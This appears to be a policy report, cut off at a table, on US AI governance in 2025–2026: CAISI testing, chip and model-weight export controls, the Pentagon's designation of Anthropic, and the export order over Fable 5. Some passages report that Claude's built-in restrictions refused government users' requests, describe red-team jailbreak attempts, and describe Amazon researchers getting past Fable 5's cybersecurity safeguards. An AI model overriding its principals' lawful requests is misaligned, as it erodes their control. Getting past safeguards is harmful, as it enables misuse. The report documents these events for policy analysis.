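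The web page also shows the centre's latest name, which follows from Trump's campaign to have AI called "Super Intelligence" (Hendrix, 2026, *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*). In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials at the centre, still better known as CAISI, would move to the White House. Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November the White House had asked staff to report to one of its offices informally (ABC News, 2026, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*). Critics fear politicians will soften the centre's findings, while others hope being closer to the President will bring it more money. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

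### A duty to report and an agreement to test

The voluntary agreements give government scientists access to the models themselves, which Biden's order had not asked for. The order had developers report on tests they had designed and run themselves. Government scientists with access to a model can also try things its developer did not think of, which provides much better evidence of how dangerous that particular model is.

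The reporting duty covered more than voluntary testing does. It applied to every company above the threshold, including unwilling ones, and required them to report a training run months before there was a model to test. It also covered the security of the weights, about which testing a model's behaviour reveals little. A developer that finds voluntary testing inconvenient can decline to sign an agreement or withhold a model. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* makes the related complaint that no company or federal agency is legally obliged to listen to CAISI's findings.

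OpenAI and Anthropic signed their voluntary agreements when they already owed the government reports and could expect more demands, so those agreements are poor evidence of what developers would do under no pressure. The agreements of May 2026 are better evidence, since the reporting duty had been gone for more than 15 months, but a company may also sign to win government customers or to head off a new mandate. The evidence therefore doesn't establish that voluntary arrangements last longer because companies prefer them.

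The agreements survived the change of President partly because the new administration had little reason to end them. They were voluntary for companies, and Lutnick could rewrite them to suit his own priorities. The same flexibility makes them easy to weaken. Trump had to sign a public order to end Biden's reporting duty, but an administration can make the testing programme ineffective by replacing its director or keeping its results private, while leaving all the agreements in force.

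## Export licences for AI chips and model weights, 2025–2026

BIS has more leverage over AI companies abroad than CAISI has over those at home, because developers train most frontier models on American-designed chips, and BIS has restricted sales of the most advanced chips to China since 2022. In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS extended the licence requirement worldwide and added a control on model weights.

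### Rationing chips by country and conduct

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, took effect on January 13, 2025, and gave exporters until May 15 to comply. It required a licence to send the most advanced AI chips to any country, and the strictness of the requirement depended on which of three tiers the country was in.

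Companies based in the United States or 18 allies, such as Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could generally buy chips for use in those countries without a licence. They had to certify, among other things, that they would not rent outsiders enough computing power to train a top model. China, Macau and the countries under an American arms embargo stayed under the existing near-ban. Each of the remaining countries, including India, Israel and Poland, had a quota. Gayed (2026) puts their number at more than 120 in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*.

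BIS set the quotas in "total processing performance" (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can perform per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An ordinary country could have chips totalling 790 million TPP by the end of 2027. Perkins Coie's *BIS publishes bold new artificial intelligence diffusion framework* estimates that this equals roughly 50,000 high-end chips, and the other estimates in this table use the same conversion.

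| Who could receive the chips | Total processing performance | High-end chips |
|---|---|---|
| One buyer with a small order, per year, without a licence | 26.9 million | about 1,700 |
| A whole country, through ordinary licences, to 2027 | 790 million | about 50,000 |
| The same country, if its government gave security assurances | 1.58 billion | about 100,000 |
| One approved data-centre company in one country, early 2025 | 633 million | about 40,000 |
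| The same company by 2027 | 5.06 billion | about 320,000 |

By 2027 a single approved company could have installed more than six times as many chips as all the ordinary licence holders in its country combined. To be approved, it needed a record of good physical, cyber and personnel security at large data centres, or a credible plan for it. It also needed a record of respecting human rights, or a plan to do so, according to the copy of the guidelines on CustomsMobile, a site that republishes trade regulations. It could not have ties to the foreign military and intelligence bodies that the export rules restrict. If one company owned the chips and another operated them, both needed approval.

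American cloud companies could get a wider approval to build data centres around the world, but they had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. No more than a quarter could be outside the allied group, and no more than 7 percent could be in any one country outside that group. A company with a million chips could therefore have put up to 70,000 of them in Brazil.

A government could double its chip quota by promising to protect the chips, and a company could qualify for a far larger one by securing its buildings and screening its staff. BIS said it wanted the quotas to encourage these measures. But it limited the allowance for approved foreign companies to keep them about 12 months behind the size of cluster it expected the most advanced models to need.

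The quotas and standards were public, so a data-centre company in Poland could work out what better security was worth before paying for it. A company negotiating privately for a licence has no published terms to work from. The main objection was that buyers limited by quotas would turn to other suppliers. Gayed, who writes for investors and favours free markets, says the rule drove allied governments to negotiate with suppliers outside the United States. BIS never applied the rule, so we can't know whether it would have done more to encourage better security or to drive buyers away.

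### The control on model weights

The rule also created a new export classification, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold used in Biden's 2023 order. Sending such weights to any country required a licence, which BIS would deny by default, according to LexBlog. The exemption for companies in allied countries covered weights as well as chips. The control also applied to weights produced abroad on chips made with American technology, according to King & Spalding.

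BIS was mainly worried about the theft of model weights, which, unlike chips, a thief can copy and send anywhere at once. The rule therefore governed where a developer stored its weights and how well it guarded them. It added no restrictions on customers who used a model through an app or API, and it did not limit what the model could do.

BIS exempted open models, whose weights anyone can download, explaining that it generally does not require licences for them. Oddly, a developer needed permission to store a closed model on a server in India, but not to publish the same weights worldwide, including in China. A developer would rarely publish a valuable model just to avoid an export licence, so the exemption probably mattered less to the leading American companies than it might appear.

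### A repeal in two steps

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told his staff not to enforce it in the meantime, according to Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). Chip companies and foreign governments had protested against the rule for months.

The announcement was a press release, though, and an agency cannot repeal a regulation with a press release. The text stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations for another 18 months. According to Pillsbury, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, in November 2025 to decide whether the press release was itself a rule. Agencies must submit their rules to Congress, which can vote to overturn them. On February 26, 2026, BIS sent the White House a final rule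 for review, under an agenda entry for rescinding parts of the Diffusion Rule, and withdrew it about two weeks later (Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026)).

Meanwhile, companies had to guess which parts of the Diffusion Rule still applied. For example, exporters had needed a licence since 2023 to supply advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world. The Diffusion Rule had moved this requirement to a different section of the regulations, so exporters asked BIS whether it had lapsed along with the rest. BIS confirmed in guidance of May 31, 2026, that the requirement still applied (Holland & Knight, 2026).

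The Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded the regulations behind the Diffusion Rule in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that took effect on publication on November 19, 2026. The regulations had been in place for 675 days, but according to the new rule, the Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced".

The November rule also removes the control on model weights, classification 4E091, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The control's status had been unclear because BIS did not address it when announcing the rescission, as the firm's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* noted at the time. Gayed's list of deletions also includes the regulations' definition of model weights and the provision on weights produced abroad. The United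 States therefore no longer has a published export control written specifically for model weights, but BIS can still act against a particular model by letter, as it did with two of Anthropic's in June 2026.

According to Morrison Foerster, two parts of the Diffusion Rule survive: an exemption for companies that make or store chips, and the worldwide reach of American controls over advanced chips made abroad with American technology.

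### Selling the H20 back to China

The Trump administration made individual deals over chips while the Diffusion Rule went unused. The best documented deal concerns the H20, which Nvidia designed for China to stay just within the limits BIS set in 2023.

On April 9, 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China, because buyers might use the chips in a supercomputer or divert them to one. Five days later, the government added that the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia warned investors to expect a charge of up to $5.5 billion for unsold stock and purchase commitments, and the actual charge was $4.5 billion. Nvidia also said it had been unable to ship $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter and expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the next.

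Nvidia announced on July 14 that the government had promised to grant the licences after all. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the decision was part of a trade deal over rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers need and China had begun to restrict in April. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the H20 controls a negotiating chip. BIS had withdrawn its letters to the makers of chip-design software earlier that month, during the same trade truce. Lutnick also argued, as Nvidia long had, that Chinese developers who can buy American chips are less likely to switch to Chinese ones. That may be right, but it was equally true when the government stopped the sales in April.

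In August, President Trump confirmed that Nvidia and its rival AMD would give the government 15 percent of their revenue from such chips in China in return for export licences, and said he had first asked for 20. This looked unlawful on two grounds. The Constitution forbids Congress to tax exports, and the Supreme Court has enforced that ban strictly. ECRA also bars the government from charging a fee to consider a licence application. It is hard to call a payment voluntary when a company makes it to get a licence, though the government could argue that the money was neither a tax nor a fee because the companies had agreed to pay.

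The question never got a proper test because the companies best placed to sue wanted the licences. Nvidia told investors in late August that officials expected 15 percent or more but had published no regulation requiring it, and that such an arrangement could expose the company to lawsuits.

The arrangement also produced little revenue to share. Although the American government gave up its restriction on the H20, Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying the chip and summoned Nvidia at the end of July over alleged security flaws in it. Nvidia sold about $50 million of H20s in the quarter that ended in October, and the government's 15 percent share of that would be about $7.5 million.

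### The terms for the H200

In December 2025, Trump went further and said he would allow sales of the H200 to China, as BNN Bloomberg's *How Nvidia's Jensen Huang got entangled* (2026) recounts. The H200 has roughly six times the computing power of the H20, and the government's share was to be 25 percent.

BIS published the terms on January 15, 2026. It would judge applications for the H200, its equivalents and weaker chips case by case instead of presuming denial. According to the Commerce Department, the exporter must certify that American customers have enough of the chip, that production for China will not take factory capacity from them, and that the buyer has adequate security. An independent laboratory in the United States must also test the chips. The rule (Federal Register, 2026) caps shipments to China and Macau at half the number sold for use in the United States, and requires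 the buyer to screen its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access to the chips.

The testing requirement also let the government collect its share as an import duty. Factories in Taiwan make these chips, so a chip bound for China now had to enter the United States first. The day before BIS published the rule, Trump imposed a 25 percent tariff on imports of certain advanced chips, including the H200. The government has clear statutory authority to collect import duties, and collecting its share this way avoids the ban on export taxes. A court might still judge the tariff by its purpose rather than its form, but it is much easier to defend than the August arrangement.

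Under the volume cap, Nvidia could send 500,000 H200s to China if it sold a million to American customers. That is ten times the number of similar chips that the Diffusion Rule would have allowed an ordinary country through licences by 2027. Critics of the sales objected that Chinese developers are short of computing power more than anything else.

In exchange for allowing exports of the H20 and H200, the government got a share of the revenue from both chips and, for the H20, a supply of magnets. It asked for no commitments about how anyone trains, tests or releases a model. The closest thing to a safety condition is the set of customer screening and security rules for the H200, which concern who can use the chips.

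### What G42 gave up for chips

Chip licences changed the conduct of at least one AI developer, G42, an Abu Dhabi company that runs data centres and has built Arabic-language models. Its chairman is the Emirati national security adviser. American officials worried about its links with Chinese companies, including the equipment maker Huawei, and from 2023 exporters needed a licence to send advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates.

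G42 moved away from Chinese suppliers and investments before it got the chips. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the *Financial Times* in December 2023 that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both the US and China. By February 2024 its investment fund had sold its Chinese holdings, including a stake in ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 and took a seat on its board. In consultation with the US and UAE governments, the companies signed an agreement that committed G42 to follow US export rules and to meet security and customer-screening standards. G42 also agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its operations.

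The chips followed slowly. Microsoft has said that licences from the Biden administration let it build up the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips in the Emirates, and that a September 2025 licence allowed 60,400 more. In May 2025, two days after BIS announced the end of the Diffusion Rule, the American and Emirati governments unveiled a plan for an enormous AI campus in Abu Dhabi that G42 would build. The Emirates promised to fund American data centres at least as large and to align their security rules with American ones. That November the Commerce Department let G42 itself buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, provided it met security and reporting requirements overseen by BIS.

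Microsoft does much of the checking on whether G42 complies. It told Reuters in 2024 that it could impose financial penalties if G42 broke the agreement, and could enforce them through arbitration in London instead of the Emirati courts. This gives the agreement some force, but Microsoft has also invested in G42 and earns money from the partnership, so it has reasons to be lenient. The government has a stronger check because it can refuse the next licence, and G42 will keep needing newer chips. Neither the full agreement nor the detailed licence terms are public, so outsiders have to rely on the companies and BIS to learn whether G42 is keeping its promises.

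The licences are probably the main reason G42 broke with China, since Xiao himself explained the break as a choice between suppliers. The case that they also led to G42's work on safety is weaker. G42 was among the 16 developers that signed voluntary safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and it later published a framework for testing its most capable models. But most of the other signatories made the same commitments without comparable pressure over chips.

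### Renting chips from abroad

All these controls applied to whoever received the chips. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS advised in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that renting out computing power was not an export. A Chinese company that could not buy advanced chips could therefore rent thousands of them in a Malaysian data centre.

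The interim final rule of November 2026 narrows that gap by requiring a licence to ship advanced chips anywhere if the exporter knows they will go into a data centre that supplies a large amount of computing power to a company based in China, Macau or an arms-embargoed country. Foreign subsidiaries of such companies also count. The rule does not classify rental itself as an export. If a data centre takes on such a customer after receiving the chips, it needs a licence then. BIS will decide applications case by case. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that pick products for an online shop, and does not cover the use of hosted models, which is being debated separately.

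A "large amount" means more than 12 million in total processing performance, or about 760 high-end chips by Perkins Coie's conversion. Morrison Foerster notes that data centres linked to operate as one are counted together. Each chip performs around 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 760 of them running at 40 percent of their maximum speed would take about ten years to reach the 10²⁶ operations of a frontier training run. The limit therefore applies to companies far too small to train a leading model from scratch. It also applies to customers who only want to run a model, which takes much less computing power.

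The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that buyers will pass them on. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter files reports. BIS also restored its older licence requirements for several groups of countries, including the one with the United Arab Emirates, so it keeps its leverage over G42.

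In its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS gave evasion as its reason for the rule and said, unusually, that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it. A scandal at Nvidia influenced the timing. American investigators had been looking into Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia computing power and bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia's chips in about two years, according to *The powerful figures caught up in the Nvidia scandal* (Bragg, 2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on November 12 after reports of affairs, one of them with a former Megaspeed executive suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. He returned to the job 11 days later, according to *The Jensen Huang and Nvidia controversy* (Betz, 2026).

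BIS released the rule within days of the resignation and without first asking for comments (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) called it the first policy response to the scandal. But Wiley describes the rule as long-awaited, and Morrison Foerster say the industry had expected parts of it, so the scandal probably explains the rule's timing better than its contents.

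For a foreign data-centre company, the new system rewards good conduct less clearly than the Diffusion Rule would have. Gayed lists the approval scheme for secure data centres, along with its quotas, among the deletions. A Malaysian company can no longer earn a large allowance by meeting published standards. It has to apply for licences with no assurance of getting them, while an American competitor in the same country is exempt because its headquarters are in the United States.

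BIS says it may also impose import restrictions or new licence requirements on countries that tolerate evasion, or lower their status in the export control system. Data centres that were already selling large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies have until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. Those that continue without one risk losing access to further American chips.

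## The Pentagon's supply-chain designation of Anthropic

The US government used chip licences to push foreign companies to be stricter about who could use American technology. In early 2026 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, pushed Anthropic, an American developer, to loosen its limits on military use of its models. The department had no export licence to withhold, so it used its power as a customer.

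### Two restrictions

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the history of the dispute, most of which the two sides agreed on, in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. From March 2025 the Defense Department used Claude Gov, a version for national-security work. Claude Gov's usage policy allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

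These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the department used the model and had no technical means of enforcing them. The department did not treat the limits as a danger at first. While they were in force, it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years.

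That autumn the two sides began discussing a wider deployment on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Emil Michael, the under secretary handling the talks, that Claude was not reliable enough to use in lethal weapons without human control. He also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

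On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services. The argument then became public. Amodei published an essay calling for firm limits on democracies' own use of AI, and newspapers quoted Hegseth as saying the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

### The ultimatum and the ban

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's capabilities, called Anthropic's concerns understandable, and gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the department, the department's partners or any other agency. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26.

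At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump posted on Truth Social that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Defense Department and others six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on X and added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic.

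Among civilian agencies, the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, suspended access to Claude that day, and the Treasury removed it within a week.

The formal designation came after the announcement. Michael wrote a four-page memorandum on the risk on March 2, Hegseth signed the determination on March 3, and Anthropic received notice on March 4. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the contract, "I think we are very close here". Later that week the department's chief information officer ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

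Anthropic sued in California and Washington on March 9. Michael said the same day that he saw little chance of reviving the talks, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Official Sees Little Chance to Revive Anthropic AI Deal* (2026).

### What the statutes were written for

Hegseth relied on two procurement laws. Congress passed the older one, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, in 2010 because it feared that global supply chains exposed military computer systems to attack. The law defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. The department's 2012 instructions describe the attackers as foreign intelligence services, terrorists and other hostile elements.

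Under § 3252 the Secretary can exclude a supplier from contracts for sensitive systems, such as those used for weapons, military command and intelligence. He must first determine in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and he must explain this to Congress. The law does not require the hearing that an American contractor normally gets before the government bars it from contracts.

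The other statute, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Its definition of a supply-chain risk covers manipulation by any person, not only an adversary. A company excluded under it has 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington for review (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic therefore had to challenge the two designations in different courts. The administrative law blog Notice & Comment describes the 2018 law as rarely used and says the department could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement instead.

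Neither law let Hegseth do everything he had announced. A designation under § 3252 covers only work on national security systems, so an aircraft manufacturer could still lawfully use Claude for its payroll. The government's lawyers later conceded that Hegseth had no statutory basis for banning contractors from all business with Anthropic. But he never withdrew the post, and the department can quietly deny a contractor its next contract.

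### The cost to Anthropic and its customers

More than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic about the measures. One partner switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency. Trade associations told the court that their members' contracts had been terminated and partnerships frozen, and that members might have to re-engineer products developed using Claude.

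In an estimate prepared for a lawsuit, Anthropic said that if all the measures stood, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and that its 2026 revenue would fall by several billion dollars. Even $2 billion would be ten times the full value of its agreement with the department. The government replied that Anthropic's revenue and valuation had risen. Lin gave that little weight because she had blocked most of the measures on March 26, before the growth the government cited. However, the designation under the 2018 law stayed in force throughout, so it did not by itself stop Anthropic from growing.

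### The department's case

The department argued that elected leaders and their appointees decide, within the law, how the military fights, and that a supplier may not add its own limits. Michael wrote in his memorandum that Anthropic was trying to grant itself "an operational veto". According to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026), the Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either of the disputed purposes; it objected to a private company having a say in such decisions.

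Michael gave two examples of what this could mean. He said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the restrictions. He also said an Anthropic executive later questioned Claude's use in a military operation while talking to another contractor. Before the designation, Amodei told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use.

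The department also worried that Anthropic could build its own moral judgments into a future version of the model without telling anyone, since nobody can fully inspect what training has put into an AI model. Michael argued that Anthropic's refusal and its hostile comments to the press had destroyed the trust needed to accept this risk.

The concern about reliability has some merit. If software refuses a commander's order, the commander has a problem whether the refusal comes from malice or principle. An early analysis in Lawfare argued that the designation went beyond the statute, but accepted that Claude raised real questions about vendor reliability.

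### Anthropic's case

Anthropic did not claim a right to the department's business. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier, and had written that military decisions belong to the department, not private companies. He presented the restrictions as a judgment about how the models behave, although the company also said that abandoning the restrictions would betray its founding purpose.

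Anthropic argued in court that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing it for speaking publicly about AI safety. It also argued that an openly stated contract term is not sabotage, and that the Pentagon had made the designation without a hearing. The government's conduct helped Anthropic's case. Hegseth had threatened to declare Claude essential to national security three days before he called Anthropic a threat, and he expected the military to keep using Claude for up to six months.

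The first contradiction is weaker than it looks, because a military that depends on a supplier is more vulnerable to that supplier's restrictions. Michael's email of March 4 is harder to explain, because he was still trying to sign a contract with Anthropic just after describing it as a hostile party and an unacceptable threat.

### The ruling in California

On March 26, Lin issued a preliminary injunction against the President's instruction, Hegseth's post and the § 3252 designation. On August 27, she ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She found that the government had retaliated against protected speech, citing Hegseth's complaint about the company's "arrogance" and Michael's statement that the risk had grown as Anthropic became more hostile in the press. She also held that the government owed an American company notice and a chance to respond before it imposed the measures, because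 it had shown no emergency.

She read § 3252 as aimed at covert acts and reasoned that a supplier does not become an adversary by insisting on contract terms. The department also skipped required steps. Its regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract, wrote it. Hegseth's letters to Congress did not discuss less intrusive measures.

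The department's technical argument narrowed during the lawsuit. In a declaration on March 17, Michael warned that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot access a model once the department has installed it, and the government did not dispute this. It argued instead that a future version might contain hidden flaws. Lin replied that the department tests each version before using it, and that any AI supplier could pose the same risk.

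Anthropic lost its claim that the President had exceeded his constitutional powers. The judgment also does not require anyone to buy Claude, and MeriTalk noted that the department can still lawfully choose another supplier.

### The ruling in Washington

The appeals court in Washington refused on April 8 to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. The judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against judicial interference in how the military gets AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The department reaffirmed the designation on June 3, and Anthropic challenged that decision too (Foretek, 2026, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*).

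On September 25 the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. According to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026), the majority found ample support for a finding of risk because Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and because the two sides had disagreed over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an ongoing operation abroad. The majority also held that the department had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because the company favoured regulating AI, and that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to object.

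Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Unlike hidden sabotage, a disclosed limit lets a buyer plan around it or buy elsewhere. The department's best reply is that even Anthropic cannot predict everything its model will refuse.

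The two rulings can both stand because they concern different statutes, but the judges disagree about the government's motive. The ultimatum supports the majority in Washington, because Hegseth's threat was conditional on a contract term and came two days before Amodei's public refusal. The breadth of the ban supports Lin, because a dispute over military contract terms does not explain why the Federal Housing Finance Agency had to stop using Claude.

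The ultimatum also weakens the department's security argument, because if officials feared that Anthropic would sabotage its models, a new contract would not have reduced that risk. To use a designation as leverage, the government has to offer to withdraw it in return for a concession, which makes it harder to believe that the designation rests on a security risk.

### Where the cases stand

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the Washington case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse wrote that it would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch in three major cases since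 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

Lin's judgment was still in effect after the September ruling. The government had appealed her March injunction, but both sides agreed to pause the appeal until the Washington court ruled. Civilian agencies may therefore use Claude, but the designation under the 2018 law still excludes it from the Defense Department's supply chain.

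Congress may bar the department from designating domestic companies in future for declining contract terms. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that a defence bill for the coming year contained such a ban by late July. The ban would be of little use unless it covered both statutes.

### What changed, and what rivals accepted

Some agencies returned to Anthropic's models within weeks. On April 7 the company announced that it would offer Mythos, a new model, for defensive cybersecurity work, and ten days later Amodei discussed it with senior White House officials. News reports that Anthropic submitted to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California indicated that NASA and the National Security Agency had begun deploying Mythos. NASA had cut off at least some access to Anthropic's services weeks earlier. The National Security Agency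 is part of the Defense Department, which was supposed to be removing Anthropic's products from all its systems.

It is less clear how far the rest of the department got in cutting ties with Anthropic. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse states that the department cancelled its contracts with the company and began removing Claude. But government lawyers opposing a permanent injunction told Lin that Anthropic had not yet lost its federal contracts.

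Anthropic did not give up its two restrictions. Michael's email suggests that the pressure nearly produced a compromise in early March, but the lawsuits ended those talks. Anthropic made its concessions during the negotiations, when the department was asking for changes as an ordinary customer. The dispute also damaged the relationship, and some people later saw the June export order as a continuation of the dispute.

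OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. In a memo to his staff, which the news site The Information published on March 4, Amodei wrote that the deal relied on a "safety layer", which he dismissed as "safety theater". He was not a neutral judge, since OpenAI had just taken his customer. A technical safeguard can block a request even if the contract permits it, whereas Anthropic's contract clauses prohibited certain uses but could not block them. If OpenAI's safeguard blocked many requests, the department would presumably object, as it had to Claude's refusals.

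Hegseth had told Amodei in February that the department's many other suppliers had never raised such concerns. Some of those suppliers' employees did share them, and staff at OpenAI and Google filed a brief in a personal capacity supporting Anthropic. Lin concluded that the government wanted to make an example of Anthropic, presumably for other AI companies and defence contractors. If the warning worked, some developers will have dropped limits they would otherwise have asked for, and outsiders could not tell.

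## The June 2026 export order against two Anthropic models

In June 2026 the Commerce Department complained that Anthropic had not restricted one of its models enough, although the Defense Department had complained early that year that the company restricted its models too much. Commerce sent Anthropic an is-informed letter on June 12, and that night the company switched off its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all users worldwide. Commerce withdrew the controls 18 days later, after Anthropic changed a safeguard and made several promises about future models.

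### Who had Mythos

Anthropic first shared a Mythos model in April, warning that it was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic initially gave access to 12 American technology and financial companies so that they could repair their own software before attackers found the same flaws. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the programme then added some 40 more American companies in consultation with security agencies. By early June about 200 firms had access, according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026).

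This growth worried officials. They had approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, and Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. The White House says it first threatened Anthropic with export controls a couple of weeks before the June letter, over a foreign company's access. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source close to Anthropic says the company cut off the telecommunications firm without any such threat. The National Security Agency was also pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, according to a *Washington Post* report that Herrera and Nolan cite.

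On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Fable 5 was for the public and passed many requests about hacking or biology to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and others spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous tasks at once. Anthropic had warned at the launch that people would probably find narrower jailbreaks.

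### The letter of June 12

Two days after the launch, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Jassy added that he was concerned about the hacking abilities of every leading developer's models, not only Anthropic's. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Amazon's warning is more credible because the company has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and had little to gain from a shutdown.

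According to Anthropic, the government called the company at 1 p.m. on Friday, June 12, and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" that the caller did not explain. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., after that deadline had passed, and the models were offline by about 10 p.m.

Lutnick ordered Anthropic to apply for an individual licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model "until further notice". He threatened criminal and civil penalties. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried in News Times, says he cited export rules on technology useful to a foreign military's intelligence services but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Lawyers disagree about whether those rules apply to hosted models.

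The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. It did not cover American citizens, who could legally have kept using Fable 5. But the order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to tell citizens from foreigners, so it cut off everyone. Given a few months, it could presumably have checked passports and brought the models back for Americans.

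Officials thus got the complete withdrawal they had asked for by telephone that afternoon. An export control gives the Commerce Secretary no power to take a product away from Americans, but he could get the same result by imposing a condition that the company had no quick way to meet.

### What the two sides dispute

Officials gave most of their account anonymously to reporters, including for Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. David Sacks, an adviser to the administration on AI, posted his account on X under his own name, and *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) summarises it. Anthropic's side comes from anonymous sources and its own published statements.

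| Question | Officials | Anthropic and sources close to it |
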